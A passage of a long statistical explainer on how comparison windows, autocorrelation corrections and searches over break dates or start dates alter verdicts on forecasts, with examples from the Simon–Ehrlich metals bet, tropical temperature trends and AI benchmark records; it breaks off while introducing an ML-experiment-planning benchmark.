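# How the choice of comparison window changes the verdict on a forecast

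## Forecasts, records and the period over which they are compared

A comparison window is the period over which someone compares a forecast with what happened. Moving the start or end date can make the same forecast look wrong instead of right. Climate scientists ran into this problem with projections of global temperature. It now comes up often in arguments about how fast AI is improving, where records cover only a few years.

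The best-known example, now in textbooks, is a bet on metal prices. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust natural resources, while the economist Julian Simon expected technology to keep relieving shortages. Ehrlich bought, on paper, $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation in September 1990, Simon would pay him the difference; if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

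Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with the same five metals over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 periods, and the period he actually bet on was among the fifteen worst for him. A small change in the start date was enough to reverse the result. According to Paul Kedrosky's count, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon's unchanged forecast that the basket would be cheaper in ten years is correct for eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s and four of the ten that start in the 1990s.

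Ehrlich's wins in the replay don't show that he was right about scarcity, because consecutive periods share nine of their ten years, so a single long boom in metal prices gives him a run of wins. The results also depend on where the data end. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) had prices only up to 2007 and put Ehrlich's average return at 10.5%; in the article, with 2008 added, it is 12.8%. An older study that they cite looked only at the ten separate decades of the twentieth century. Simon won five of those by large margins and would also have won a bet over the whole century. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as a financial trade, using what each man could have known in 1980, and finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully built portfolio.

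### Comparison window, fitting window and baseline

The bet's comparison window ran from 29 September 1980 to 29 September 1990. Two other choices of date matter just as much, and people often confuse them with this window.

The baseline is the starting value and date for measuring both the forecast change and the observed change. In the bet, it was $1,000 on the first day. The fitting window is the period whose data the forecaster used to estimate the trend that the forecast extends. Strictly speaking, the bet had no fitting window, but Ehrlich later pointed out that the five metals had become more expensive between 1950 and 1975. If he had extended the trend from those years to 1990, the fitting window would have been 1950 to 1975, and the comparison window would still have been 1980 to 1990.

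The fitting window and the comparison window should not overlap, because a line fitted to a set of readings will pass close to them whether or not it predicts anything. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe the usual procedure: fit the model on the early part of a series, hold back the last part, and test the model there. They compared this with methods that ignore time order, and on 62 real-world series the tests that kept the order gave the most accurate estimates of a model's future error. They also warn that the result of a test with only one split date depends on whatever was peculiar about that date, and they repeat the advice to use several test periods from Tashman, who reviewed the design of such tests.

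Someone judging a published forecast usually can't follow that advice in full, because there is only one forecast and one record. They can still move the start and end dates and see whether the verdict changes.

### Four rules for the same record

A verdict also depends on what one measures inside the window. Four rules are in common use.

The level rule compares the forecast value with the observed value on a given date. The slope rule compares their rates of change over a period. The pace multiplier is the observed rate of progress divided by the forecast rate, so 1 means on schedule. The lead or lag is the number of months between the date the observed value was reached and the date the forecast gave for it.

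Suppose a forecaster expects an index to start at 100 and rise by two points a month, and each reading of the index is uncertain by eight points either way.

| Month | Forecast | Observed | Shortfall in points | Pace multiplier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 0.500 | 3 |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 12 | 0.500 | 6 |
| 18 | 136 | 124 | 12 | 0.667 | 6 |
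| 24 | 148 | 142 | 6 | 0.875 | 3 |

At month 24, the index was six points below the forecast. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty of eight points, so the forecast is consistent with the record by the level rule, though plenty of rival forecasts would be too. A year earlier the gap was twelve points, and the forecast would have failed the same rule. By the slope rule, the forecast was too slow over the second year, when the index rose by 2.5 points a month against a forecast of 2. Over both years together the fitted slope is 1.7 points a month, so the forecast was too fast. At month 24, the pace multiplier puts progress at seven-eighths of the forecast speed, and the lag is three months.

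The lag can be calculated from the multiplier at any given date, but the two can change differently over time. The multiplier is the time at which the forecast reached the value observed now, divided by the time that has passed. The forecast reached 142, the value observed at month 24, at month 21, so the multiplier is 21/24, or 0.875. The lag is the elapsed time multiplied by one minus the multiplier, or 24 × 0.125 = 3 months. Between months 12 and 18, the multiplier improved from 0.500 to 0.667 while the lag stayed at six months. If the multiplier holds steady at 0.875, the record falls another month and a half behind every year, even though the pace hasn't changed.

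### Why the end points count most

The usual way to get a slope from scattered readings is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The resulting slope is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)·y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of a reading, t̄ the middle date and y the reading itself. Each reading therefore enters with a weight proportional to its distance from the middle date. With ten equally spaced readings the middle is at 5.5 and the bottom of the fraction is 82.5. Raise the last reading by one unit and the slope rises by 4.5/82.5, or 0.055 per step. Raise the sixth reading by one unit and the slope rises by 0.5/82.5, or 0.006. The last point counts nine times as much as the one near the middle. The first counts just as much as the last, with the opposite sign.

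For n equally spaced readings, each end point has a weight of 6/(n(n + 1)). That is 0.2 with five readings, 0.055 with ten and 0.014 with twenty, so short windows are much more sensitive to their end points. Comparing only the first and last values, as in the metals bet, is more sensitive still. With ten dates, each end point has a weight of 1/9 and the values between them have none.

The year 1998 was unusually warm because of a strong El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. A trend for the lower atmosphere fitted from 1979 through 1998 may therefore be too steep, as Wigley explains in *Statistical Issues Regarding Trends*, an appendix to a US government report on atmospheric temperatures. A trend that starts in 1998 may be too shallow, a problem that a speaker complained about in the National Academies' *Frontiers in Decadal Climate Variability* (2016). An extreme year at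 either end of the window is only a reason to check the trend. Wigley reports that methods less sensitive to end points gave virtually the same results for the data in the government report.

An error in the baseline reading causes a related problem. Suppose the true value rises exactly as forecast, by two points a month, but the baseline reading is five points too high by chance. Every later change measured from that baseline is then five points too small, for example 7 instead of 12 at month 6 and 43 instead of 48 at month 24. The pace multiplier climbs from 0.58 to 0.90 between those months, which looks like a slow start followed by a recovery. The error also distorts the lag. It does not affect the slope, as long as the fit leaves out the baseline reading, because subtracting a constant from every later reading leaves their slope at two points a month.

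Climate scientists measure change from the average of a whole reference period, which reduces the influence of a single unusual year. They still have to choose the period, and Hawkins and Sutton (2016), in *Connecting climate model projections of global temperature change with the real world*, point out that this choice can affect conclusions about how well simulations reproduce the past climate. In a shorter account of the same work, *Connecting climate model projections with the real world*, Hawkins says there is no perfect choice and recommends repeating any quantitative comparison with other reference periods.

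Forecasters often fit a trend to all the readings up to today and then project it from today's value. An error in the latest reading then affects both the slope and the starting value, and the two errors add up. If the last of ten readings is five units too high, the fitted slope is 0.27 units per step too steep and the starting value is five units too high. Ten steps later, the forecast overshoots by 7.7 units, even if the underlying trend has not changed.

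### From slopes to doubling times

Many forecasts concern quantities that grow by a roughly constant percentage, and people plot these on a logarithmic scale. If y = A·e^(kt), then ln y = ln A + kt, which is a straight line with slope k. The quantity has doubled when e^(kT) = 2, so

doubling time T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k.

A quantity that grows from 10 to 80 in 24 months has a logarithmic slope of (ln 8)/24, or about 0.087 a month, and so a doubling time of eight months. This matches the count of three doublings in 24 months.

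The problems with end points also apply here. If ten quarterly readings follow a trend that doubles every eight months, except that the last reading is twice its trend value, the fitted doubling time drops to seven months. Over the next two years, that one-month difference raises the projected growth from a factor of 8 to a factor of nearly 11.

Because the doubling time T is a constant divided by the slope, an uncertainty that is symmetric in the slope is asymmetric in T. A slope of 0.087 ± 0.03 gives a central doubling time of eight months, with a range from about six to about twelve.

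The pace multiplier also depends on the scale. Suppose the forecast was a doubling every eight months and the record shows one every ten. Measured in doublings or in time, the multiplier is 0.8. In raw units, the forecast gain after two years was seven times the starting value and the observed gain was about 4.3 times, so the multiplier is 0.61. A multiplier for an exponential quantity is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is stated. The time-based multiplier is safer because it is the same on either scale.

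### Three reasons why windows disagree

When two windows give different slopes, the difference can come from noise, a real change in the trend, or a wrong assumption about the shape of the curve.

Noise is variation around the trend, such as the effect of El Niño on the temperature record. Wigley notes that even random readings will show stretches of apparent rise or fall, and these are more common in short windows. The standard error of a slope measures how large these chance trends should be, though the simple formula assumes that neighbouring readings are independent.

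In a real change, the process itself jumps or begins to run at a different rate. Wigley describes a series that cools, jumps upward once, and then cools again. A straight line fitted to the whole series shows warming, though temperatures were falling for nearly the whole period. Analysts can address this by adding a breakpoint, a date at which the fitted trend may change slope. But an analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one will find an impressive break more easily than chance alone would suggest.

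Assuming the wrong curve can make the fitted slope depend on the window, even when the data have no noise and no event has changed the trend. Suppose a quantity equals the square of the time elapsed in years. A straight line fitted from year 0 to year 10 has a slope of 10, and one fitted from year 10 to year 20 has a slope of 30. The quantity followed the same rule throughout, so the difference comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve.

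Noise, a real change and a wrong choice of curve affect the slopes in a long record differently. If the cause is noise, the slopes scatter in both directions as the window moves, and they vary less as it lengthens. If there was a real change, windows entirely before its date give similar slopes, as do windows entirely after it. If the curve is wrong, the slope drifts steadily in one direction as the window moves.

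In a short record, the traces these explanations leave are hard to tell apart. The invented index above (100, 106, 112, 124 and 142) is consistent with all three. A single straight line comes within five points of every reading, well inside the uncertainty of eight. Two lines with a break at month 12 come within two points, as does a smooth upward curve. Extended to month 36, the single line gives 158, the line fitted from month 12 onward gives 171, and the curve gives 188. The original forecast for that month was 172, so it would be too high, almost exactly right or too low, depending on why the first and second years disagreed. The disputes over warming after 1998 and over a speed-up in AI around 2024 both require telling these explanations apart in real data, with far more candidate dates to choose from.

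## Correcting for autocorrelated data

The standard error of a slope, the usual size of its chance variation, has a simple formula if the readings are equally spaced and each one misses the trend line independently of the others:

standard error = σ √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where n is the number of readings and σ is their typical distance from the line. In general, the variance of a least-squares slope is σ² / Σ(t − t̄)². With equal spacing, that sum comes to n(n² − 1)/12.

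The error in the trend shrinks quickly as the window lengthens. With one reading a year and a scatter of 0.1, the error is 0.32 per decade after five years, 0.11 after ten and 0.039 after twenty. Doubling the window divides the error by about 2.8, while doubling the number of readings in an average divides its error by only 1.4, because a longer window also puts readings further from the middle date, where they affect the trend more.

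Errors in time series are rarely independent. A strong El Niño can keep temperatures high for months, producing a run of readings above the trend line. If the run falls near the end of the window, it tilts the line far more than one odd month would. The simple formula treats every month of the run as independent evidence, which makes the standard error too small.

The usual measure of this persistence is ρ, the correlation between each reading's residual (its distance from the line) and the next reading's residual. When ρ is about 0.6 or higher, the true error of a slope is more than twice what the simple formula gives, according to *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 2001).

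### Effective sample size

The standard correction asks how many independent readings would carry as much information as the correlated ones. It assumes a first-order autoregressive model, in which each residual equals ρ times the previous residual plus a new random shock. Residuals k steps apart then have a correlation of ρᵏ, and the variance of the average of n readings is

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

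In a long series, k/n is negligible wherever ρᵏ is not. The sum is then close to ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which equals ρ/(1 − ρ), so the bracket becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The average of n_eff independent readings would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two variances equal gives

n_eff = n (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The same factor applies to a slope fitted to a long series, because neighbouring readings have nearly the same weight in the fit. In a trend test, the analyst uses n_eff − 2 instead of n − 2 to estimate the scatter, which multiplies the standard error by √((n − 2)/(n_eff − 2)).

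In *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences*, Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000) applied the correction to satellite and weather-balloon temperatures. They ran the test three ways: with no correction, with n_eff in the standard error only, and with n_eff also setting the degrees of freedom, which determine how large a gap the test requires. In simulations by Nychka and colleagues, the full correction came closest to the right rate of false alarms, though it still produced too many. The choice of method mattered most for the lower stratosphere between 1979 and 1993, where all but one of the trends differed significantly from zero at the 10% level without the correction, and only one did with it.

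### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster expects an index to rise by 0.20 per decade. The trend fitted to 15 years of annual readings is 0.05 per decade, with a yearly scatter of 0.1 around the line.

The uncorrected standard error is 0.1 × √(12/3,360), or 0.0060 per year, which is 0.060 per decade. The gap between forecast and observation is 0.15 per decade, or 2.5 standard errors. A 5% test with 13 degrees of freedom requires a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so it rejects the forecast.

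If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 15 × 0.5/1.5 = 5, and the standard error grows by a factor of √(13/3) to 0.124. The gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, so the forecast is consistent with the record.

If the trend, scatter and ρ all stay the same while the window lengthens, the corrected test eventually rejects the forecast again:

| Years | Uncorrected error | Effective readings | Corrected error | Gap in corrected errors | Gap needed to reject |
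|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.060 | 5.0 | 0.124 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 6.7 | 0.076 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.028 | 8.3 | 0.053 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 10.0 | 0.039 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

So "consistent" after 15 years meant only that the record was too short to expose an error of this size.

The formula was also derived for long series, and fifteen readings is a short one. If the analyst knew that ρ was exactly 0.5 and the scatter exactly 0.1, adding up the correlations term by term would give a standard error of 0.089 and a gap of 1.7. The forecast would still pass, but by a smaller margin.

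### The correction in real records

The 2000 paper by Santer and colleagues gives the trend in one satellite series for the lower atmosphere over three windows. The trend was −0.054°C per decade from 1979 to 1993, −0.011 from 1979 to 1997, and +0.061 from 1979 to 1998. The corrected 95% intervals were ±0.30, ±0.17 and ±0.23, so none of the trends differed significantly from zero, even though the sign changed. Adding 1998 widened the interval because that year's El Niño increased both the scatter and the autocorrelation. The effective sample size fell from 14 to 11, although the record was a year longer.

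The same series shows how the uncorrected formula can make a result look more precise without any new data. For 1979 to 1993, it gives an interval of ±0.17 with 15 annual averages and ±0.09 with 60 seasonal ones, though both sets of averages come from the same record. After the correction, the seasonal interval is the wider of the two.

The correction became central to a dispute about warming in the tropics. Climate models gave an average warming of 0.215°C per decade in the tropical lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1999, while a satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) showed 0.060°C. In 2007 Douglass and colleagues treated the observed trend as exact and concluded that the models were wrong. Their method gives a gap of 7.2 standard errors. *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere* (Santer, Thorne and colleagues, 2008) found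 a ρ of 0.89 in the monthly UAH readings, so the 252 months carried about as much information as 14 or 15 independent ones. The gap was 1.1 standard errors when the observed trend's corrected error was included.

That verdict depended on the end date too. In *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2009), critics of the 2008 paper, repeated its test with windows ending in each year from 1999 to 2008. For the same UAH series, the gap became significant at the 5% level when the window ended in 2008. With a one-sided test of whether the models warm too fast, it was significant for windows ending in 2006 or later. In a rival record that Remote Sensing Systems built from the same satellites, the gap for this layer never became significant. Most of the model runs stopped in 1999, so the results for later windows also depend on the assumption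 that the modelled trends continued unchanged, which Santer and colleagues had themselves called reasonable.

### Other ways to allow for correlated errors

Cochrane–Orcutt regression removes the correlation from the data before fitting the final line. The analyst fits an ordinary line, estimates ρ from its residuals, then subtracts ρ times the previous reading from each reading and transforms the dates the same way. With ρ = 0.5, a reading of 0.40 that follows one of 0.30 becomes 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. The analyst repeats these steps until the estimate of ρ barely changes. If the first-order model is right, the remaining errors are independent, so an ordinary fit to the transformed values gives a valid standard error.

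The first reading has no predecessor, so Cochrane–Orcutt drops it. Prais–Winsten regression keeps it, multiplied by √(1 − ρ²) to give it the same error variance as the other transformed readings. Keeping it matters in a short window, where the slope depends heavily on the end points. Both methods assume equally spaced readings, a constant ρ and a correctly chosen trend shape.

Newey–West errors leave the fitted slope alone and change only its uncertainty. The steps are:

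1. Multiply each residual by its distance in time from the middle date.
2. Add up the squares of these products.
3. Add twice the sum of the products of neighbouring terms, then of terms two steps apart, and so on up to a chosen cut-off L. The terms k steps apart get a weight of 1 − k/(L + 1).
4. Divide the total by the square of Σ(t − t̄)² and take the square root.

The method works without a first-order model and allows the scatter to change over time, but it assumes that correlations fade by the cut-off and that the record is much longer than the cut-off. In the invented example, with the correlations known exactly, L = 2 would multiply the variance of the slope by 1.6, instead of the 2.2 given by the full sum. *Multivariate trend comparisons between autocorrelated climate series with general trend regressors* describes a related method that works when the form of autocorrelation is unknown,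 as long as shocks eventually die away.

The block bootstrap estimates the slope's uncertainty by resampling the residuals. The analyst fits a line, cuts the residuals into blocks of consecutive values, draws blocks at random with replacement, and adds them back to the line to make an artificial record. Refitting the slope to thousands of such records shows how much it varies by chance. Keeping neighbouring values together preserves the correlation inside each block. The blocks must be much longer than the correlation lasts but much shorter than the record, which is hard to do with only 15 readings. There are only 11 possible blocks of five consecutive readings, and each artificial record uses just three blocks.

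Poppick, Moyer and Stein (2017), in *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record*, tested the block bootstrap and four other methods on artificial series with autocorrelated noise but no trend. The block bootstrap did worst at the smallest sample sizes, even with block lengths chosen in its favour, and could do worse than assuming independence. A test that used the correct first-order model did better, though it was somewhat overconfident in small samples. Choosing the noise model automatically from the data also worked badly, so a flexible method can be riskier than a simple assumption when there are few readings.

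### Comparing overlapping forecasts

Autocorrelation can also come from the way people issue forecasts. Suppose someone forecasts a price 12 months ahead every month. The errors of the January and February forecasts both include any unexpected price changes in the 11 months they share. If the price moves by independent monthly shocks, the two errors have a correlation of 11/12, or 0.92, and the correlation reaches zero only for forecasts issued at least 12 months apart. Two years of monthly forecasts give 24 errors but cover only 35 months of price changes. The ten-year metal bets in the replay by Kiel and colleagues overlapped for the same reason.

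The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this when comparing the accuracy of two forecasts. For each date, the analyst calculates a loss for both, such as the squared error, and subtracts one from the other. If the forecasts are equally accurate, these differences should average zero. For forecasts made h steps ahead, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n)

where d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ its variance and γₖ the covariance between differences k steps apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because well-made forecasts issued h or more steps apart no longer share any surprises. The test doesn't require unbiased or normally distributed errors. It does assume that the average difference and its covariances stay the same over time, so it can mislead if one forecast was better early on and the other later.

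With few observations, the statistic exceeds its threshold too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying it by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n)

and comparing the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten forecasts made one step ahead, a statistic of 2.5 falls to 2.4 and still exceeds the threshold of 2.3. With ten forecasts made four steps ahead, it falls to 1.6. In samples this small, the estimated sum of covariances can even be negative, in which case there is no statistic to correct.

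The Diebold–Mariano test can show that one forecast beat another, but both may have been poor. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, instead test whether forecasts agree with outcomes over several horizons at once, using a block bootstrap to set the rejection threshold. They applied the test to a standard model's forecasts of large losses on the S&P 500 share index, from one to ten trading days ahead. The test rejected the forecasts overall, and the mismatch grew with the horizon. It also shows which horizons contributed most to the rejection, so the analyst need not pick one in advance.

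### What the corrections can miss

All the first-order corrections need a value for ρ, and estimates from short series tend to be too low. A fitted line absorbs some of the slow drift in the data, so the residuals change sign more often than the true errors do. If the true ρ is 0.5, the residuals from a line through 15 readings have an average autocorrelation of only about 0.24. With ten readings, the average is about 0.1, and the formula then gives an effective sample size of eight instead of the correct 3.3.

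McIntyre and McKitrick's published code includes a version of the formula that guards against this by adding 0.68/√n to the estimated ρ. They attribute this version to Nychka and colleagues. For the 252 months of UAH data, it lowers the effective sample size from 15 to 9 and raises the standard error from 0.136 to 0.184. In the invented example, it leaves 2.9 effective readings out of 15. With ten readings and an estimated ρ of 0.5, it leaves fewer than two effective readings, so the standard error can't be calculated.

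A first-order model can also miss longer-lasting correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the correlation between readings ten years apart is only 0.001, but some natural processes fluctuate over decades. Santer and colleagues acknowledge that the first-order formula tends to overstate the effective sample size. They add that this bias made their test more likely to find a conflict between models and observations, and it still found none.

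Estimates of long-term autocorrelation depend on which trend the analyst fits. When Poppick and colleagues fitted a straight line to global temperature since 1880, the residuals showed much more slow variation than when they fitted a curve based on the factors that drive warming. A straight line through a curved record leaves long runs of readings on the same side, and the correction treats these runs as noise. This increases the standard error, so a forecast can pass the test because the analyst fitted a trend of the wrong shape.

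The forecast is also uncertain. Five runs of one Japanese climate model, identical except for their starting conditions, produced tropical trends between 0.04 and 0.37°C per decade for 1979 to 1999. When a forecast and a record have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the invented example, the 30-year window gave a gap of 3.8 standard errors, but if the forecast of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.10, the combined error would be √(0.039² + 0.10²) = 0.107 and the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. A forecast with a large standard error is therefore hard to reject, and passing the test is weaker evidence in its favor.

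### Short records of AI progress

Charts of AI progress often plot the best score so far on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, against the release date of the model that achieved it. Such a series may have about ten points, and it breaks several of the assumptions behind these statistical tests.

Uneven spacing is the easiest to handle. The general formula for the standard error, σ/√(Σ(t − t̄)²), works with any dates. The correlation between errors can also depend on the time between readings instead of their order. If errors a year apart have a correlation of 0.5, those five months apart have 0.5^(5/12), or 0.75, and those one month apart have 0.94. A single ρ between each model and the next would give all these gaps the same correlation.

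Record scores are harder to deal with because they can only rise. Suppose that a new model appears every month and that true ability is 102 in month 1 and rises by two points a month. The month 1 model scores eight points too high by luck, setting a record of 110. If every later model's score matches its true ability, the record stands until the month 6 model scores 112. The record has then risen by two points in five months, while ability has risen by ten.

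Luck can also make record scores rise when models aren't improving. If ten equally able models have independent, normally distributed errors, the best of their ten scores will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high. The usual tests assume that errors around the trend line average zero. Record scores violate this assumption, and a larger n_eff wouldn't fix that. An analyst can instead fit the trend to all models, including those that set no record, or simulate scores under the forecast and compare the simulated records with the real ones.

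Models also share their test tasks, so a scoring mistake in the hardest tasks changes the results of every model strong enough to attempt them, and adding more such models doesn't average it away. Resampling the tasks and recalculating all the scores each time captures part of this uncertainty, if the benchmark has enough tasks and results are available for each one. Wigley's advice to subtract one temperature series from another before estimating the error, when the two have common noise, also applies to comparing two models. Subtracting their scores task by task removes the effect of the difficulty that both models faced.

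About ten points are too few to estimate ρ, the Newey–West cut-off or the right block length. Even without the downward bias, an estimate of ρ from ten readings has a standard error of roughly 0.3. The analyst can still assume a range of values and see whether the verdict changes. For ten equally spaced readings whose errors do average zero, the first-order formula gives:

| Assumed ρ | Effective readings | Standard error multiplied by |
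|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | no estimate |

A gap of three uncorrected standard errors is enough to reject a forecast if the autocorrelation ρ is zero. At ρ = 0.2, the same gap equals 2.3 corrected standard errors. The test requires 2.6, so the forecast passes.

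## Correcting for a period chosen after seeing the data

The corrections for autocorrelation assume that the analyst chose the window without looking at the data. In that case, a 5% test wrongly rejects a correct forecast one time in twenty. If the analyst tries several windows and keeps the one with the largest gap, a correct forecast has several chances to be rejected, so the error rate is higher than 5%.

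With k independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. Twenty years of annual readings contain 66 different windows of ten years or more. These windows share many readings, so their tests tend to give similar results. The chance of at least one false rejection is therefore lower than the formula gives for 66 tests, but still well above 5%.

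Even someone who runs only one test may have searched for the date. An analyst who plots a record, notices a bend in 2020 and then tests for a change in 2020 has already compared all the other dates by eye. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) point out in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* that a whole field can also search this way. Each researcher may try a single date, but they choose it knowing which dates worked for others.

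The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 66 windows, the forecast is rejected only if at least one window has a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecast is correct) below about 0.0008. The correction is valid however the tests are related, but it is much too strict when the windows overlap this heavily. More precise methods calculate how large the largest test statistic from the overlapping windows would be by chance.

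### Searching for a breakpoint

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the average of a series changed on a given date. A single average for the whole series leaves a sum of squared errors S₁. Separate averages before and after the date leave a smaller sum, S₂. The F statistic compares the improvement with the remaining scatter:

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 2))

With 20 readings, S₁ = 60 and S₂ = 45, F is 15/2.5 = 6. If the analyst had chosen the date before seeing the data, the change would be significant at the 5% level, which requires an F of only 4.4.

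Andrews's *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993) covers the case where nobody knows the break date beforehand. In the version now called the sup-F test, the analyst calculates F at every admissible break date, takes the largest value and compares it with a higher threshold. Admissible dates usually exclude the first and last 15% of the record, because a few readings at one end can easily have an unusual average.

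For a change in one parameter in a long record, the 5% threshold for the F statistic is 3.84 if the analyst fixed the date in advance. If the analyst searched for the date, the threshold rises to about 8.7 for a search through the middle 70% of the record and about 9.8 for the middle 90%, according to a standard large-sample approximation. The F of 6 in the example is then no longer significant.

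These thresholds are hard to calculate correctly. In a correction published ten years later, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (2003) reported that his thresholds for eight parameters had been too low, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) provides a way to calculate exact large-sample thresholds.

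The thresholds above also don't apply to a straight line fitted against time, because the largest F then has a different distribution. An analyst can instead simulate many series with no break, run the same search on each, and see how often chance produces an F as large as the real one. Studies of changes in the rate of global warming, and Epoch AI's finding that AI progress sped up in April 2024, both need to account for a break date chosen by searching the data.

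A significant sup-F is evidence against a single unchanging trend, but it doesn't prove that the change was sudden, because a gradual change can also produce a large F.

### Choosing where the comparison window begins

Hansen and Timmermann studied what happens when a forecaster tries different dates for separating the fitting window from the comparison window. Their test checks whether adding predictors to a simple model improves its forecasts. The forecaster re-estimates both models as each new reading arrives, so the only free choice is when to start counting errors.

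In simulations where the extra predictor was useless, a 5% test should have favoured the larger model 5% of the time. Trying every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the record and keeping the best result raised that rate to 15%. With five useless predictors, the rate was nearly 22%.

False alarms were most common with late start dates. A search confined to dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the record still gave false alarms more than 10% of the time. Those dates leave a short comparison window, which is also the worst kind for detecting a real improvement. Anyone who judges a forecast on recent data therefore needs to be especially careful about how they chose the period.

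The correction takes the smallest p-value from the whole search and calculates how often chance would produce one that small. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would be about as strict, even though the search covers every date in the middle 80% of the record.

Hansen and Timmermann used monthly data from 1926 to 2010 to test whether the default spread, the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, helps predict US stock returns. Comparison windows that began between the early 1950s and early 1970s often gave p-values below 0.05 or 0.10, while earlier and later ones did not. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which rose above 0.10 after the correction. For the dividend yield, the smallest p-value was below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction. In a similar test of inflation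 forecasts, the smallest was about 0.02, but it was not significant after the correction.

### Choosing how much history to fit

Forecasters also choose the length of the fitting window. A model re-estimated every month from the latest 60 readings will produce different forecasts from one that uses the latest 120. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, applied three standard forecast tests to simulated records of 200 readings in which the null hypothesis was true. Keeping only the best result across all fitting windows from 30 to 170 readings produced false rejections between 17.5% and 25.3% of the time, depending on the test. Trying only five lengths still produced them about 13% to 14.5% of the time.

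One proposed correction is to take the largest test statistic from all the window lengths and raise the threshold to match. For two models that are not versions of each other, searching windows from 15% to 85% of the record raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.75. Another proposed test averages the statistic across all the lengths, so a single lucky window affects it less.

Testing with only one window length can also miss a useful predictor. In one simulation, a predictor was useful for only the first 80 of the 200 periods. A test with a fitting window of 40 readings detected it 90% of the time, but a window of 80 readings lowered that to 23%. The corrected search detected it 94% of the time, despite its higher threshold.

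Rossi and Inoue compared exchange-rate forecasts based on interest-rate differences with a forecast of no change, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 for eight countries. With a single fitting window of 120 months, the interest-rate model did significantly better for Canada and Italy. When they searched across window lengths and corrected for the search, they found an advantage for six countries, mostly with shorter windows. When they tested the average across window lengths instead, they found one only for Canada, so for the other five countries the result depended on particular window lengths.

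### Following accuracy through time

A search over window lengths can find evidence that one forecast was better, but it doesn't show when it was better. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010), a moving-window version of the Diebold–Mariano test, helps identify when.

The analyst averages the loss differences over a moving window of m readings instead of the whole record. Dividing each average by its standard error gives a path through time:

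Fₜ = (average loss difference over the m readings around t) / (σ/√m)

Here σ² is the long-run variance of the loss differences, which allows for autocorrelation. The analyst then draws two horizontal lines, one above zero and one below. If the two forecasts are equally accurate throughout, the whole path should stay between them with 95% probability. The lines are further apart than ±1.96 because the path has many chances to cross them.

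Suppose forecast A's monthly loss is one point higher than forecast B's for five years and one point lower for the next five. Over the ten years, the average difference is zero, so the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test detects no difference in accuracy. If σ is 2.2 and the moving window m is 60 months, the path starts at about +3.5 and ends at about −3.5. The thresholds are roughly ±2.8 when the window covers half of the period, so the path crosses both.

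This kind of reversal happens in practice. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) reports Giacomini and Rossi's finding that interest-rate spreads predicted economic activity in some periods but not in others. Their test still requires the analyst to choose m, the length of the moving window, and a long window can average out a short failure. Rossi and Inoue also note that the test takes the length of the fitting window as given.

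### A break in TasteVal

A recent AI benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), shows how much a date search can matter. It measures how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs them on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. The human baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt from at least two experts.

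Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. The performance multiplier is the model's final score on a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1, regardless of how much computing time the model used.

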